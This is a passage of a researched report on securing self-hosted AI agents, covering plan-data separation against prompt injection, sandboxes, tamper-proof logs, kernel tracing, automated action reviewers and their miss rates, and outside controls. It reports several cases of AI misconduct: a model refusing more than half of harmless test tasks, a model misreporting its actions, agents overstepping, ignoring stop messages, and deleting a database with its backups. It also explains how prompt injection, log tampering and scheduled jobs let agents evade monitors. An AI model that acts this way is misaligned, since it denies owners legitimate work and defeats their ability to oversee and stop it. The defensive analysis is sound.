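Suppose an attacker posts an instruction in the channel to forward all its messages. The instruction may mislead the reading model, but that model has no tools, and the program contains no step that forwards anything. The attacker could still get the reading model to return a false address. To keep the program from using it, the interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these labels against a set of rules before each tool call. If the rules require a recipient's address to come from a trusted source, the interpreter blocks the message,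 because anyone in the channel could have supplied the address.

When the program combines two pieces of data, the result takes on the restrictions of both. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may receive a summary of the two. Likewise, anything made partly from untrusted text is untrusted.

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues describe, uses similar labels but lets the planning model choose one step at a time. It hides untrusted results behind variable names, so the model can pass on an e-mail without reading it. If the next step depends on what the e-mail contains, a separate model can answer a question about it in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker might still cause a wrong answer but can't use a yes or no to send the planning model a new instruction.

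### What this separation costs

Separating the plan from the data makes agents complete fewer tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 97 simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. In each test, a main agent handed parts of the work to sub-agents. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL also between agents |
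|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Another model tested, Claude Fable 5, refused more than half of these harmless tasks. On the 45 it accepted, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

In the attack tests, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the average success rate of prompt injections across all five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the remaining successful attacks crossed from one agent to another. In one, the main agent copied text from a website into its instructions for a sub-agent, and the sub-agent's planning model treated that text as trusted. Passing data separately from instructions stopped these attacks too, but usually caused more tasks to fail. GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so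 its results show only the drawbacks of separation. Attackers who adapt their methods to the model would be a harder test.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without rules about where data may go. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning these rules on halves CaMeL's success on a set of banking tasks. FIDES had a smaller loss, completing 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent when run without rules. With suitable rules, it stopped every attack in its test suite. The FIDES tests used older models and a fixed set of attacks.

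Most of CaMeL's failures occur because it plans in advance, so the agent can take only the branches that the planning model foresaw. This is especially a problem for agents that operate a screen, where a pop-up or a changed menu can require a different click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out many possible branches in advance. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, although it improved some smaller open models by up to 19%.

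Weaker models generally lost more in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, which is a drawback for fully local agents. But a strong remote model can write the plan while a local model reads the private data, as in the division of work between cloud and device described earlier. The owner then has to keep private details out of the request to the remote model.

### What it cannot express

Some tasks don't fit this design. If an owner asks an agent to do whatever the landlord's latest e-mail says, the steps it must follow are in the untrusted text, so either the system has to refuse or the owner has to decide to trust the landlord.

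CaMeL also checks each tool call separately, so it can't easily enforce a rule about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every support ticket it opens. CaMeLoT enforces such rules by examining all possible paths through the program before it runs. Because this analysis is approximate, it can reject some safe programs.

Separated data can still be false. Foerster and colleagues showed that a fake cookie notice on a web page could steer an agent into a harmful branch that was already part of its plan. Labels can also miss indirect leaks. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a variable only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its old value and its "public" label, but anyone who sees that value learns something about the balance. If the planning model misunderstands the owner, the interpreter will carry out the wrong plan as long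 as that plan breaks no rule.

### NemoClaw, IronClaw and ClawLess

These three systems combine the layers differently. The first two descriptions apply to the versions that Pirch and colleagues examined in spring 2026.

| | NemoClaw | IronClaw | ClawLess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design | OpenClaw inside a container | new runtime with a sandbox for tools | existing agents on top of gVisor |
| Files | access to set paths, some read-only | sandboxed tools see only the workspace | separate rules for each file |
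| Network | filter around the whole agent | address list for sandboxed tools | can block sending after a sensitive read |
| Credentials | outside the agent's direct reach | resisted the credential-theft test | agent can use them but not read them |

NemoClaw protects the computer around the agent, but the agent itself is still OpenClaw, so attacks on its memory or between its users still worked, and a skill can still redirect a trusted tool to a malicious program. Fewer of the attacks described earlier worked against IronClaw, partly because it lacks some of the features they target. However, an attacker could change its configuration and fetch an arbitrary web page, so its address list evidently didn't cover every route.

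ClawLess has the most detailed rules. It translates them into limits on individual system calls and uses a solver, a program for checking logical statements, to find settings that violate the rules. It also runs scripts that the agent downloads in a second, tighter sandbox. But the solver checks only the rules, not the software that enforces them. Lu and colleagues assume that gVisor and the hardware have no flaws, though they acknowledge that this is never true in practice. They also report no attack tests or speed measurements, so the design is promising but unproven.

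Owners who want OpenClaw's features can protect their computers better with NemoClaw. IronClaw is a better choice for those who can do without some of the features. With either one, owners still have to restrict the accounts the agent can use.

### A household agent that prepares payments

Suppose an agent on a home desktop reads mail, files invoices and prepares payments from a bank account that holds $8,000. It needs only a few permissions:

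| Resource | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Mail | read a separate mailbox that receives forwarded invoices |
| Files | read the invoice folder and add to it, but not change or delete anything |
| Payments | prepare payments to payees on the owner's list, up to $500 each and $1,500 a month |
| Network | contact the mailbox, the bank, the owner's chat service and a local model server |
| Messages | write to the owner in one chat |

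It has no shell or browser, and it can't install skills or change its own settings. The next table starts with an agent with full access and adds one layer at a time. The attacker is assumed to control everything the model outputs, except in the last two rows, where the plan is fixed and the attacker can only falsify what the model reads.

| Layer added | Loss that remains possible |
|---|---|
| None | all files and mail, other online accounts, $8,000 |
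| Virtual machine | all mail, other online accounts, the invoices, $8,000 |
| Restricted invoice folder | the same, but old invoices stay intact |
| Egress filter | the same, but stolen data has to leave through the mail, bank or chat service |
| Passwords in a proxy, separate read-only mailbox | copies of invoices, $8,000 |
| Narrow tools with a payee list and limits | $1,500 a month, paid to known payees |
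| Fixed plan and separate reading model | the same amount, through false or misread invoices |
| Owner releases each payment | a false invoice that the owner approves, or an overlooked one |

The virtual machine protects the computer but leaves all the money at risk. Moving the invoices to a separate mailbox helps protect the owner's other accounts, because an attacker who can read an ordinary inbox may be able to take them over using password-reset links. The payee list and the spending limits do the most to protect the money, but only if the payment tool or the bank enforces them outside the agent's control.

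Small gaps remain even then. A payment's reference line can carry private information to the payee, so the tool should accept only an invoice number there. The attacker's best chance is to get a new account onto the payee list, for example with an e-mail saying that a supplier has changed banks, a fraud that also targets people who pay their own bills. The owner should enter new accounts by hand and confirm them by calling the supplier on a known number.

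Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a stricter payment rule:

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "in every state on every path", and "tainted" means that a value comes from an untrusted source, so the rule forbids any payment with a tainted recipient or amount. It would block every payment in this household, because the amount always comes from an outside invoice. The owner can keep the rule for recipients and make an exception for amounts within the limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of exception "endorsement", meaning that a policy lets less trusted data influence a protected decision.

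Because the steps are the same every time, nobody needs a model to plan them. The owner can have the program written once, check it and reuse it. A small local model then only has to find the supplier, the invoice number and the amount. Bills from unknown suppliers and unusually large bills go to the owner.

### Why safe settings are often off

This household agent is much safer than a default installation but much less useful. It can't ask a supplier about a mistake, look up an unfamiliar company or write a script to repair a damaged file. Many people install an agent for this kind of help. Each restriction also takes work to set up, and a list of permitted addresses needs updating whenever a service changes address.

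Developers have their own reasons for loose defaults. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux, so its developers leave it off to keep the program compatible with Windows and macOS. Projects that aim for broad functionality tend to add security only where it doesn't get in the way. They have an incentive to do so, because a blocked task annoys a new user on the first day, while an attack may come months later or never. In May 2026, OpenClaw had about 366,000 stars on GitHub, compared with 20,000 for NemoClaw and 12,000 for IronClaw. OpenClaw had a head start of several months, but its lead still gives developers little reason to put restrictions first.

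Pirch and colleagues argue that an agent should be safe without expert configuration, because ordinary users can't judge what each setting does. A runtime could start with few permissions and request more when a task needs them, as phone apps do. That would bring back some of the approval prompts that people learn to ignore, so the requests would have to be specific and infrequent. An owner who wants both web research and help with private files can run a separate agent for each, so that neither has access to both the web and private data. The owner then has to move results between them, and text from the web is still untrusted after the move.

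## How can the owner see what the agent is doing, and stop it?

Containment limits the damage an agent can do, but the owner still has to find out when something goes wrong. The agent's report isn't enough, because it can be correct and still leave out a theft, as in the poisoned e-mail example.

### What to record, and where

Pirch and colleagues list the events a runtime should record: incoming messages, including those the gateway rejects, the construction of the model's input, tool calls, permission checks, newly installed skills, use of credentials, changes to memory, network requests and outgoing messages. The record of each tool call should include its arguments, because "sent an e-mail" looks the same whether the recipient was the owner or a stranger. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that saves permission decisions, tool calls and outcomes as structured events,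 which the owner can replay after a failure to find which call caused it.

Most agents log to an ordinary file that their own tools can change. In the case study, attackers could tamper with the log files of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, and only Nanobot prevented it. OpenClaw keeps its logs and session data in its own directory, which other users of the same computer may be able to read, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw threat model MAESTRO framework analysis*.

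The runtime should be able to add log entries but not change old ones. Linux can make the log file append-only, but an agent with administrator rights could remove that setting. It is safer to send each entry immediately to another machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the sender delete any. OpenClaw supports OpenTelemetry, a standard for sending such records to other software.

A chain of fingerprints can reveal changes to a log. The fingerprint of entry *i* is

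*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is the text of the entry, ‖ means "joined to", and *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is practically impossible to forge. A change to entry 40 changes every fingerprint from there on. If the owner regularly saves the latest fingerprint on a phone, nobody can rewrite the earlier entries unnoticed. The chain doesn't stop an attacker from adding false entries after taking over the machine.

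A complete log contains the same private mail as the agent's input, so it needs the same protection. It should refer to passwords by name and never contain the passwords themselves.

### The transcript

The transcript is the message list together with any reasoning the model wrote. Of the usual records, only the transcript shows the owner's request alongside what the agent did in response. In the bank statement theft, it would show a search for bank statements right after the agent read the newsletter. The operating system would record only an ordinary connection by the mail tool, and the router would record only an encrypted exchange with the usual mail provider.

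The model's written reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action, but it can also mislead. The model OpenAI shelved in September sometimes misreported its actions. The runtime's record of tool calls is better evidence of what happened than the model's explanation.

The transcript also omits much of what happens inside a tool. If the agent runs a script, the transcript contains the command and its output, but not which files the script opened or which programs it started.

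### Tracing in the kernel

A program must go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or make a network connection, so the kernel is a good place to observe all three. With eBPF, which Pirch and colleagues used to judge their attacks, an administrator loads a small program into the running kernel and attaches it to an event, such as a particular system call. The kernel first checks that the program will finish and will access only permitted memory. The program then runs whenever the event occurs and passes a record to ordinary software for storage. In *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tracer that follows processes and files slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%.

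A simple tracer watches one process and can miss most of an agent's work. When the agent runs a command, the operating system creates a child process with its own number, which the tracer must also follow. Following the agent's child processes still misses containers, because the agent starts them through Docker's background service and the new process becomes a child of that service. Pirch and colleagues made their tracer follow both child processes and Docker's activity. In their tests, this covered every combination of agents, sub-agents and tools in containers.

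Scheduled jobs are harder to trace. If an agent writes a script and schedules it to run every hour, the system's scheduler starts the script, perhaps long after the agent has exited. *AgentSight* (2025), an earlier tracer, connects the model's output to system events by checking which process started which, how close together events were and whether their arguments match. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that these checks fail when an unrelated process runs the script hours later.

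AgentLoupe numbers each new request to the model and attaches that number to the processes and files the request leads to. If a scheduler later opens one of those files, such as a script, the number passes from the file to the new process. In tests, Bao and colleagues traced a scheduled job back to the request that had created it, and a command back to an instruction that an earlier session had left in a file. These cases show that the method can work, but they haven't measured how often it connects unrelated events or misses real connections. The tool slowed three programming tasks by 4.5% to 8%.

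A kernel trace can show that a process changed the schedule, but not whether the owner asked for the change. AgentLoupe supplies that context by reading the agent's exchange with the model before encryption. Many local model servers use unencrypted connections within one machine, so a fully local agent would probably need a different way to capture the exchange.

The kernel has to remain trustworthy, because whoever controls it can also control the tracer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a tracer on the host can't see individual system calls inside it. The owner has to run a tracer inside the virtual machine and send its records out immediately, so they survive if the agent later takes control of the virtual machine.

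### The network

A router or firewall outside the agent's machine keeps recording which addresses the machine contacts, when, and how much data it sends, even if an attacker fully controls the machine. From these records, the owner would notice a 17 GB model file leaving the house but not a password inside a chat message, because encryption hides the content.

Network records also show little of what happens on the machine. A security company's marketing chief notes in TechRadar's *How to move from AI discovery to AI enforcement* that local models make no outbound calls to inspect. A fully local agent could delete every file it has access to and generate no outside traffic. The proxy that holds the agent's credentials is a better place to record outgoing messages, because it handles them before encryption and can log each recipient.

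| Record | What it shows | What it misses | What the agent must not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | requests, reasoning, tool calls | actions inside scripts and later jobs | the log |
| Kernel trace | processes, files, connections | whether the owner wanted the action | the kernel |
| Network record | outside addresses, times, amounts | local actions, encrypted content | the router |

### Letting software review the actions

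Few owners will read thousands of log entries, and those who do may find the harm only after it is done. Software can instead check each action before it runs. Rules are fast and predictable, and they work well for limits such as a maximum payment. But it is hard to write a rule that determines whether an instruction to "clean up old branches" of a programming project permits deleting the shared copies as well as the local ones. A second model can try to assess such cases, though it may get them wrong.

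Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, combines fixed rules with a reviewing model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. Riskier actions, including most shell commands, go to the reviewer, which gives a one-word answer and reasons at length only if that answer is to block. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. This keeps instructions on a web page from reaching the reviewer and prevents the agent from talking it into a bad decision.

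In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the one-word filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the reasoning stage also let more harmful actions through, and the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

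An outside test, summarised second-hand in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, produced much worse figures. The testers wrote 128 scenarios that varied how risky an action was and how much it would affect. The system missed 81% of unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of permitted ones. This was partly because the rules let some actions through without review, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among the riskier actions meant for the reviewing model. Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, so these figures may not describe the current version.

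People may do no better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic reviewer stopped 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so an owner with something to lose would probably be more careful.

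OpenClaw has an optional system for reviewing the actions of self-hosted agents. According to OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, the system applies rules first, then reviews low-risk actions that the rules don't cover. Uncertain cases go to a person. CodePipelines' *OpenClaw adds auto approvals for exec commands* (2026) reports that the reviewer is separate from the agent's own model.

A local reviewer takes memory and time from the agent. Even a separate model small enough for a phone needs about 2 GB, plus its own attention cache, and a graphics card that already holds a dense 27-billion-parameter model may not have room for the reviewer too. The agent's model can do the review itself in a fresh message list, which saves memory, but an input that misled it the first time may also mislead it during the review.

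On a DGX Spark that generates 12 tokens per second, 200 tokens of reasoning take 17 seconds. Reasoning about every call in a 20-round task would add about five and a half minutes to a 17-minute task. If a quick filter sends only 8.5% of calls on for reasoning, as Anthropic's did with harmless actions, the reasoning adds about half a minute.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the agents in a small office take 5,000 actions a day, and one action in 10,000 is harmful. That is one harmful action every two days. The reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

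*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions it flags. Here it is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999), or about 0.9%. The office gets about 50 false alarms a day and a real one roughly every two days. Whoever handles them will soon stop looking closely.

Reviewing only the irreversible actions changes the result. The last two rows below show this case, assuming that 100 of the 5,000 actions are irreversible and that these include all the harmful ones.

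| Reviewer | Actions reviewed per day | False alarms per day | Real alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 1% of harmless actions | 5,000 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.9% |
| Anthropic's quick filter alone | 5,000 | 425 | 0.47 | 0.1% |
| Anthropic's full system | 5,000 | 20 | 0.42 | 2% |
| Catches 90%, flags 1% of harmless actions | 100 | 1 | 0.45 | 31% |
| Anthropic's full system | 100 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 51% |

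The improvement comes from leaving 4,900 harmless actions out of the review, not from a better reviewer. If only half of the harmful actions are irreversible, the share in the fourth row falls to 18%. The reversible half then go ahead without review, and the owner has to repair the damage from backups.

The last two rows are also somewhat optimistic, because irreversible actions tend to look suspicious even when they are legitimate. In the outside test, the false-alarm rate was 19.8% for all actions and 31.9% for the riskier ones.

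A false alarm does less harm if it doesn't interrupt anyone. When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds another way to continue. The program asks the user only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and if there is no user to ask, it ends the session.

### Stopping the agent

A stop message in the chat is only more input to the model, and the three that Summer Yue sent did not save her inbox. Owners need a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the model, such as running a command on the host machine or shutting off the agent's virtual machine.

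Even this may be too slow. ITPro's *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats?* mentions an agent at PocketOS that deleted a large production database and its backups in nine seconds. A person can interrupt a long series of deletions, but only permissions set in advance and backups the agent can't access help against a single fast command.

Ending the agent's main process can leave other parts running. Child processes and containers may continue, a system service may restart the agent, and a scheduled job may run later. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, pausing that machine stops everything inside it at once and keeps the contents of its memory for investigation. The owner still has to look for jobs the agent set up elsewhere, such as on a rented server, and can use the logs to find them.

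Next, the owner should revoke the agent's credentials from another device, because malicious software on the agent's machine could capture new passwords. Some services leave existing sessions and access keys valid after a password change, so the owner has to cancel those too. If a proxy holds all the credentials, switching it off immediately cuts off the agent's access through it, but doesn't invalidate any credential that someone has already copied.

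Revocation also limits copies on machines the owner doesn't know about. Even a copy with its own local model loses the owner's accounts.

Withdrawing a permission works only if the runtime checks it again. OpenClaw didn't always do this during long tasks until the audit exposed the flaw. A runtime can check before every tool call, or issue permissions that expire. If a permission lasts 15 minutes, the agent loses it within that time even if the order to revoke it never arrives.

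A task may then stop halfway, for instance after the agent deletes an old appointment but before it enters the new one. The log should record which steps are complete so that the owner can finish or reverse the change.

### Getting back to a clean state

An owner can recover by resetting the agent's virtual machine to a clean snapshot, as Pirch and colleagues did between tests. Before the reset, the owner can save a copy of the affected machine for investigation. The snapshots have to be stored where the agent can't delete them.

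The newest snapshot may already contain an attacker's changes. If an e-mail plants a false bank account for a supplier in the agent's memory on March 3 and the agent pays into it on March 24, a snapshot from March 20 would restore the false account. The log should show when the memory changed, so the owner can restore a snapshot from before that day. Restoring a snapshot undoes changes on the machine, but not payments or e-mails already sent.

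Before restarting the agent, the owner should compare its memory, identity files, settings, skills and scheduled jobs with a known clean copy. Restarting alone doesn't remove planted instructions, which survived five restarts in the AgentWorm experiments. According to OpenClaw's blog, owners can also review proposed skills before they take effect.

Automated checks can help with settings. SecurityWeek describes SecureClaw, an open-source tool that runs 55 checks on an OpenClaw installation. But part of it runs as a skill inside the agent, which makes it poorly suited to examining an agent that may already be compromised. OpenClaw's own audit feature also failed in the case study because it recognised only one way of writing a dangerous command. Comparing the installation with a clean copy is more reliable because it shows any change, including those that scanners miss. The restarted agent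 should begin with new read-only credentials, and the owner can restore other permissions as the logs show normal behaviour.

### Finding agents that staff installed

An organisation can't monitor or stop an agent it doesn't know about. TechRadar cites Microsoft research from February 2026 that found an average of about 37 agents per company, more than half of them without security oversight or logging.

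Help Net Security's *Astrix advances AI agent security platform to govern shadow and enterprise agents* (2026) describes a commercial product that looks for agents in the records of AI platforms, the credentials that programs use, and data from security software on computers and networks. Platform records won't reveal an agent that runs entirely on an employee's computer, but credentials can if the agent has its own access key or the employee has authorised it as a separate app. But if the agent uses the employee's login, the log shows only that the employee opened a file.

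Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* explains how companies can monitor and restrict the computer itself with Intune, Microsoft's software for managing work devices. Intune's inventory lists conventionally installed Windows programs on enrolled computers. If a banned program appears in it, Intune can mark the whole computer as non-compliant. The company can then block that computer from mail and files, even when the agent isn't running, until the employee removes the program.

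The current preview can't add editor extensions, standalone programs or npm packages to the banned list. Npm distributes JavaScript programs, and many people use it to install OpenClaw, the best-known agent. An application list alone can therefore miss OpenClaw, so Microsoft combines the inventory with information from its security software about what is running. This too covers only supported agents on Windows.

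Personal computers are outside such an inventory unless their owners enrol them. A company can close much of this gap by allowing only compliant devices to open its mail and files. It can also limit the damage an undiscovered agent could do by removing permissions that employees don't need. An agent that inherits an employee's account can use all of its permissions. ITPro cites a report by the security company Cyera, which found that people never use 96% of the permissions they have at work.

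## Who besides the owner can limit an agent on private hardware?

A company can block an agent it hasn't discovered from its mail and files because it controls both. On a private computer, only the owner has that kind of control. Other people can still influence the agent through what it needs from outside, such as a model, software updates, skills, an internet connection and accounts on other services. The company that hosts the model has the most influence, but the owner can remove that influence by switching to a local model.

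### What a model provider can do

A provider bills its customers, so it usually knows something about who they are. It can also screen their requests, limit how many they send, ban accounts and withdraw a model. Anthropic (2026) describes four layers of protection against misuse. Access controls set the safeguards for each customer, so a vetted safety tester can have looser ones. Classifiers, models trained to recognise harmful content, check each request and score the answer while the model is writing it. Slower monitoring scans conversations afterwards and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. The last layer is a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks, for example by retraining the classifiers.

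| Provider's control | Remote model | Local and remote mixed | Local model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying customers | yes | for the hosted part | no |
| Screening requests | every round | only rounds that reach the provider | no |
| Limiting rates | yes | slows the hosted part | no |
| Banning an account | stops the agent until it gets another model | local model keeps running | no |
| Withdrawing a model | stops the agent until it gets another model | local model keeps running | affects future downloads at most |

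When an agent combines a local model with a provider's hosted model, the provider can screen only what it receives, which is much less when the local model leads the work. The privacy the owner gains this way reduces the provider's oversight by the same amount.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, according to Freedom Bunker. The restriction on Anthropic's models has since ended. A similar order could not have disabled the copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already saved.

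Providers also deter attackers by keeping records. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that attackers who used hosted models risked exposing their methods and targets because the provider logged everything, and that strong open-weight models remove that risk. The argument is plausible, but Saxe infers the deterrent effect rather than measuring it. Some criminals still accept the risk. The malware CLOSEDQUORUM relies on hosted models even though strong open-weight ones are available.

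### Safeguards inside the weights

A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals at first, but its user can remove them with further training, as Air and colleagues note. Even unmodified models refuse inconsistently. In Air and colleagues' replication experiments, the largest Qwen model refused in 62% of runs against the first target, none of 114 against the second and 78% against the third. Guan and colleagues consider a service's refusals and rate limits irrelevant to a worm that needs no commercial platform.

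A developer's best opportunity to limit an open-weight model therefore comes before release, when it can test the model and then withhold the weights, delay them or publish only a smaller version. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall the weights once they are out. Later tests can still help owners choose a model. CAISI reported in July, about a month after GLM-5.2 was released, that the model resists hijacking comparatively well, but an alarming result would have come too late to keep the weights from being downloaded.

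Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which should last longer than training a model to refuse because the model never learns the material. Researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested this in 2025 by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text that could help someone make biological weapons. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, far more than earlier safeguards had.

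But the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in their input. This is a serious weakness for agents, because those with a web browser can look that information up. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking and replication. Much of the knowledge an agent needs to install a copy of itself is ordinary system administration, which its owner wants it to know.

### Runtime maintainers and skill marketplaces

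A runtime's maintainers choose its default settings, and many owners never change them. If OpenClaw turned its sandbox on by default, it would protect more people than advice does. But OpenClaw's licence lets anyone change the code and distribute the result, so the maintainers can't force anyone to keep the sandbox on. Defaults mainly protect owners who want to be safe but don't know how.

Maintainers can also repair flaws, but a fix works only after the owner installs it. An open-source project usually publishes the changed code before then, so attackers can see where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published those fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. Epoch AI didn't test OpenClaw, but OpenClaw's maintainers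 also work in public. Automatic updates would give attackers less time, but they would also let whoever controls the update system change the code on every owner's machine.

A marketplace can scan skills, require publishers to identify themselves and remove bad listings. OpenClaw's marketplace scans its skills, but malicious ones still got through in June. Removing a listing protects future customers, but installed copies keep working unless the runtime checks for withdrawn skills. An owner can also bypass the marketplace by installing a skill from a link in a chat.

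### Hardware makers

Chipmakers have some control over who gets powerful hardware. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced that month that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Members of Congress want to add chip-export rules to the annual defence bill. These measures are meant to keep advanced chips out of China. They concern a chip's location and buyer, and do not limit what a gaming card in an American home computes.

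A hardware maker could try to restrict the computation, but experience with gaming cards isn't encouraging. In 2021 Nvidia halved the speed at which some of its cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more of them would go to gamers. Within weeks the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one card, and by 2022 mining software could bypass it on others. Language models would probably be harder to single out than mining, which is a distinctive calculation, because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, as many games and photo programs now do.

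Makers of cheap connected devices could do more to limit the spread of agents. A TV box with a unique password and regular updates is harder to take over, whatever software the attacker uses.

### Online services that ask who is calling

An agent does much of its work on systems run by others, such as mail providers, banks and shops. These services can require agents to identify themselves and limit what they may do. A bank could let an agent prepare a transfer but ask the customer to approve it in the bank's own app.

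Web Bot Auth, a method that the internet's main standards body took up in 2025, uses digital signatures to identify agents to websites. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes one of them. The agent signs each web request with the other, and the website uses the published key to check the signature. If the agent misbehaves, the site can block that key without blocking everyone at the same internet address.

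A signature proves which key signed a request, not that the owner wanted the action. An agent compromised by prompt injection can still put a valid signature on the attacker's request. Agents can also leave the signature out. An agent that controls its owner's browser uses the owner's IP address and login, so its visits may look like the owner's. A service can respond by requiring extra proof from everyone for sensitive actions, but this inconveniences its human customers.

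Companies also disagree about whether agents should have to identify themselves. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped on customers' accounts without identifying itself. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same permissions as the user. If shops could exclude any agent they disliked, they could exclude those that compare their prices with competitors' prices. Requiring agents to register keys would also make it easier to track a household across sites.

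In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for public comments on how to secure AI agents, and in February it announced an initiative on standards for them. It also published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and decide what they may access. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, so they would affect home users mostly through the services and runtimes that adopt them.

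### Internet providers

An internet provider can see which addresses a household contacts and how much data it sends. A worm that probes thousands of addresses stands out, and the provider can notify the customer or cut off the infected device's connection. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's researchers recommend such monitoring and quarantine against self-replicating agents, along with an end to default passwords. Results against the Mirai botnet suggest that this approach can work.

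Quarantine works against agents that spread, but not against those that delete their owner's files or leak data by e-mail, because their traffic looks normal. It can also do harm by disconnecting an alarm system or a medical device along with an infected TV box.

### What the law covers

China has the clearest official restrictions on OpenClaw. In March 2026 its authorities moved to stop state agencies, state-owned companies and banks from using the program because they were concerned about leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and excessive energy use. These workplace rules don't forbid private use. Meanwhile, local governments in several technology centres announced support for businesses built around OpenClaw, and companies such as Tencent offered services based on it.

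The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on companies. People who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes are exempt from the duties of a deployer, the Act's term for someone who uses an AI system under their own authority. Developers who publish a model's weights, its architecture and information on its use under a free licence don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers owe to regulators and business customers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

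That relief doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers have to test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering, whether or not the weights are open. The Act doesn't specify how a developer should reduce a risk that appears after thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

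The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital components, from TV boxes to commercial software, and its reporting duties start on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give details within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Wider duties, including secure default settings, follow in December 2027. Open-source software outside commercial activity is exempt. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines, and the foundation behind OpenClaw would probably be in this group. A company that sold a ready-made agent computer would have a manufacturer's full duties, which could eventually affect the defaults most buyers get.

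### US policy on open-weight models

The United States has no general federal restriction on downloading or running an open-weight model at home. The government reviews some of the most capable models before release, but this review is voluntary. Under guidelines from August 2026, developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would submit them for testing. Open-weight models are exempt, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The review therefore leaves out the models that nobody can withdraw after release.

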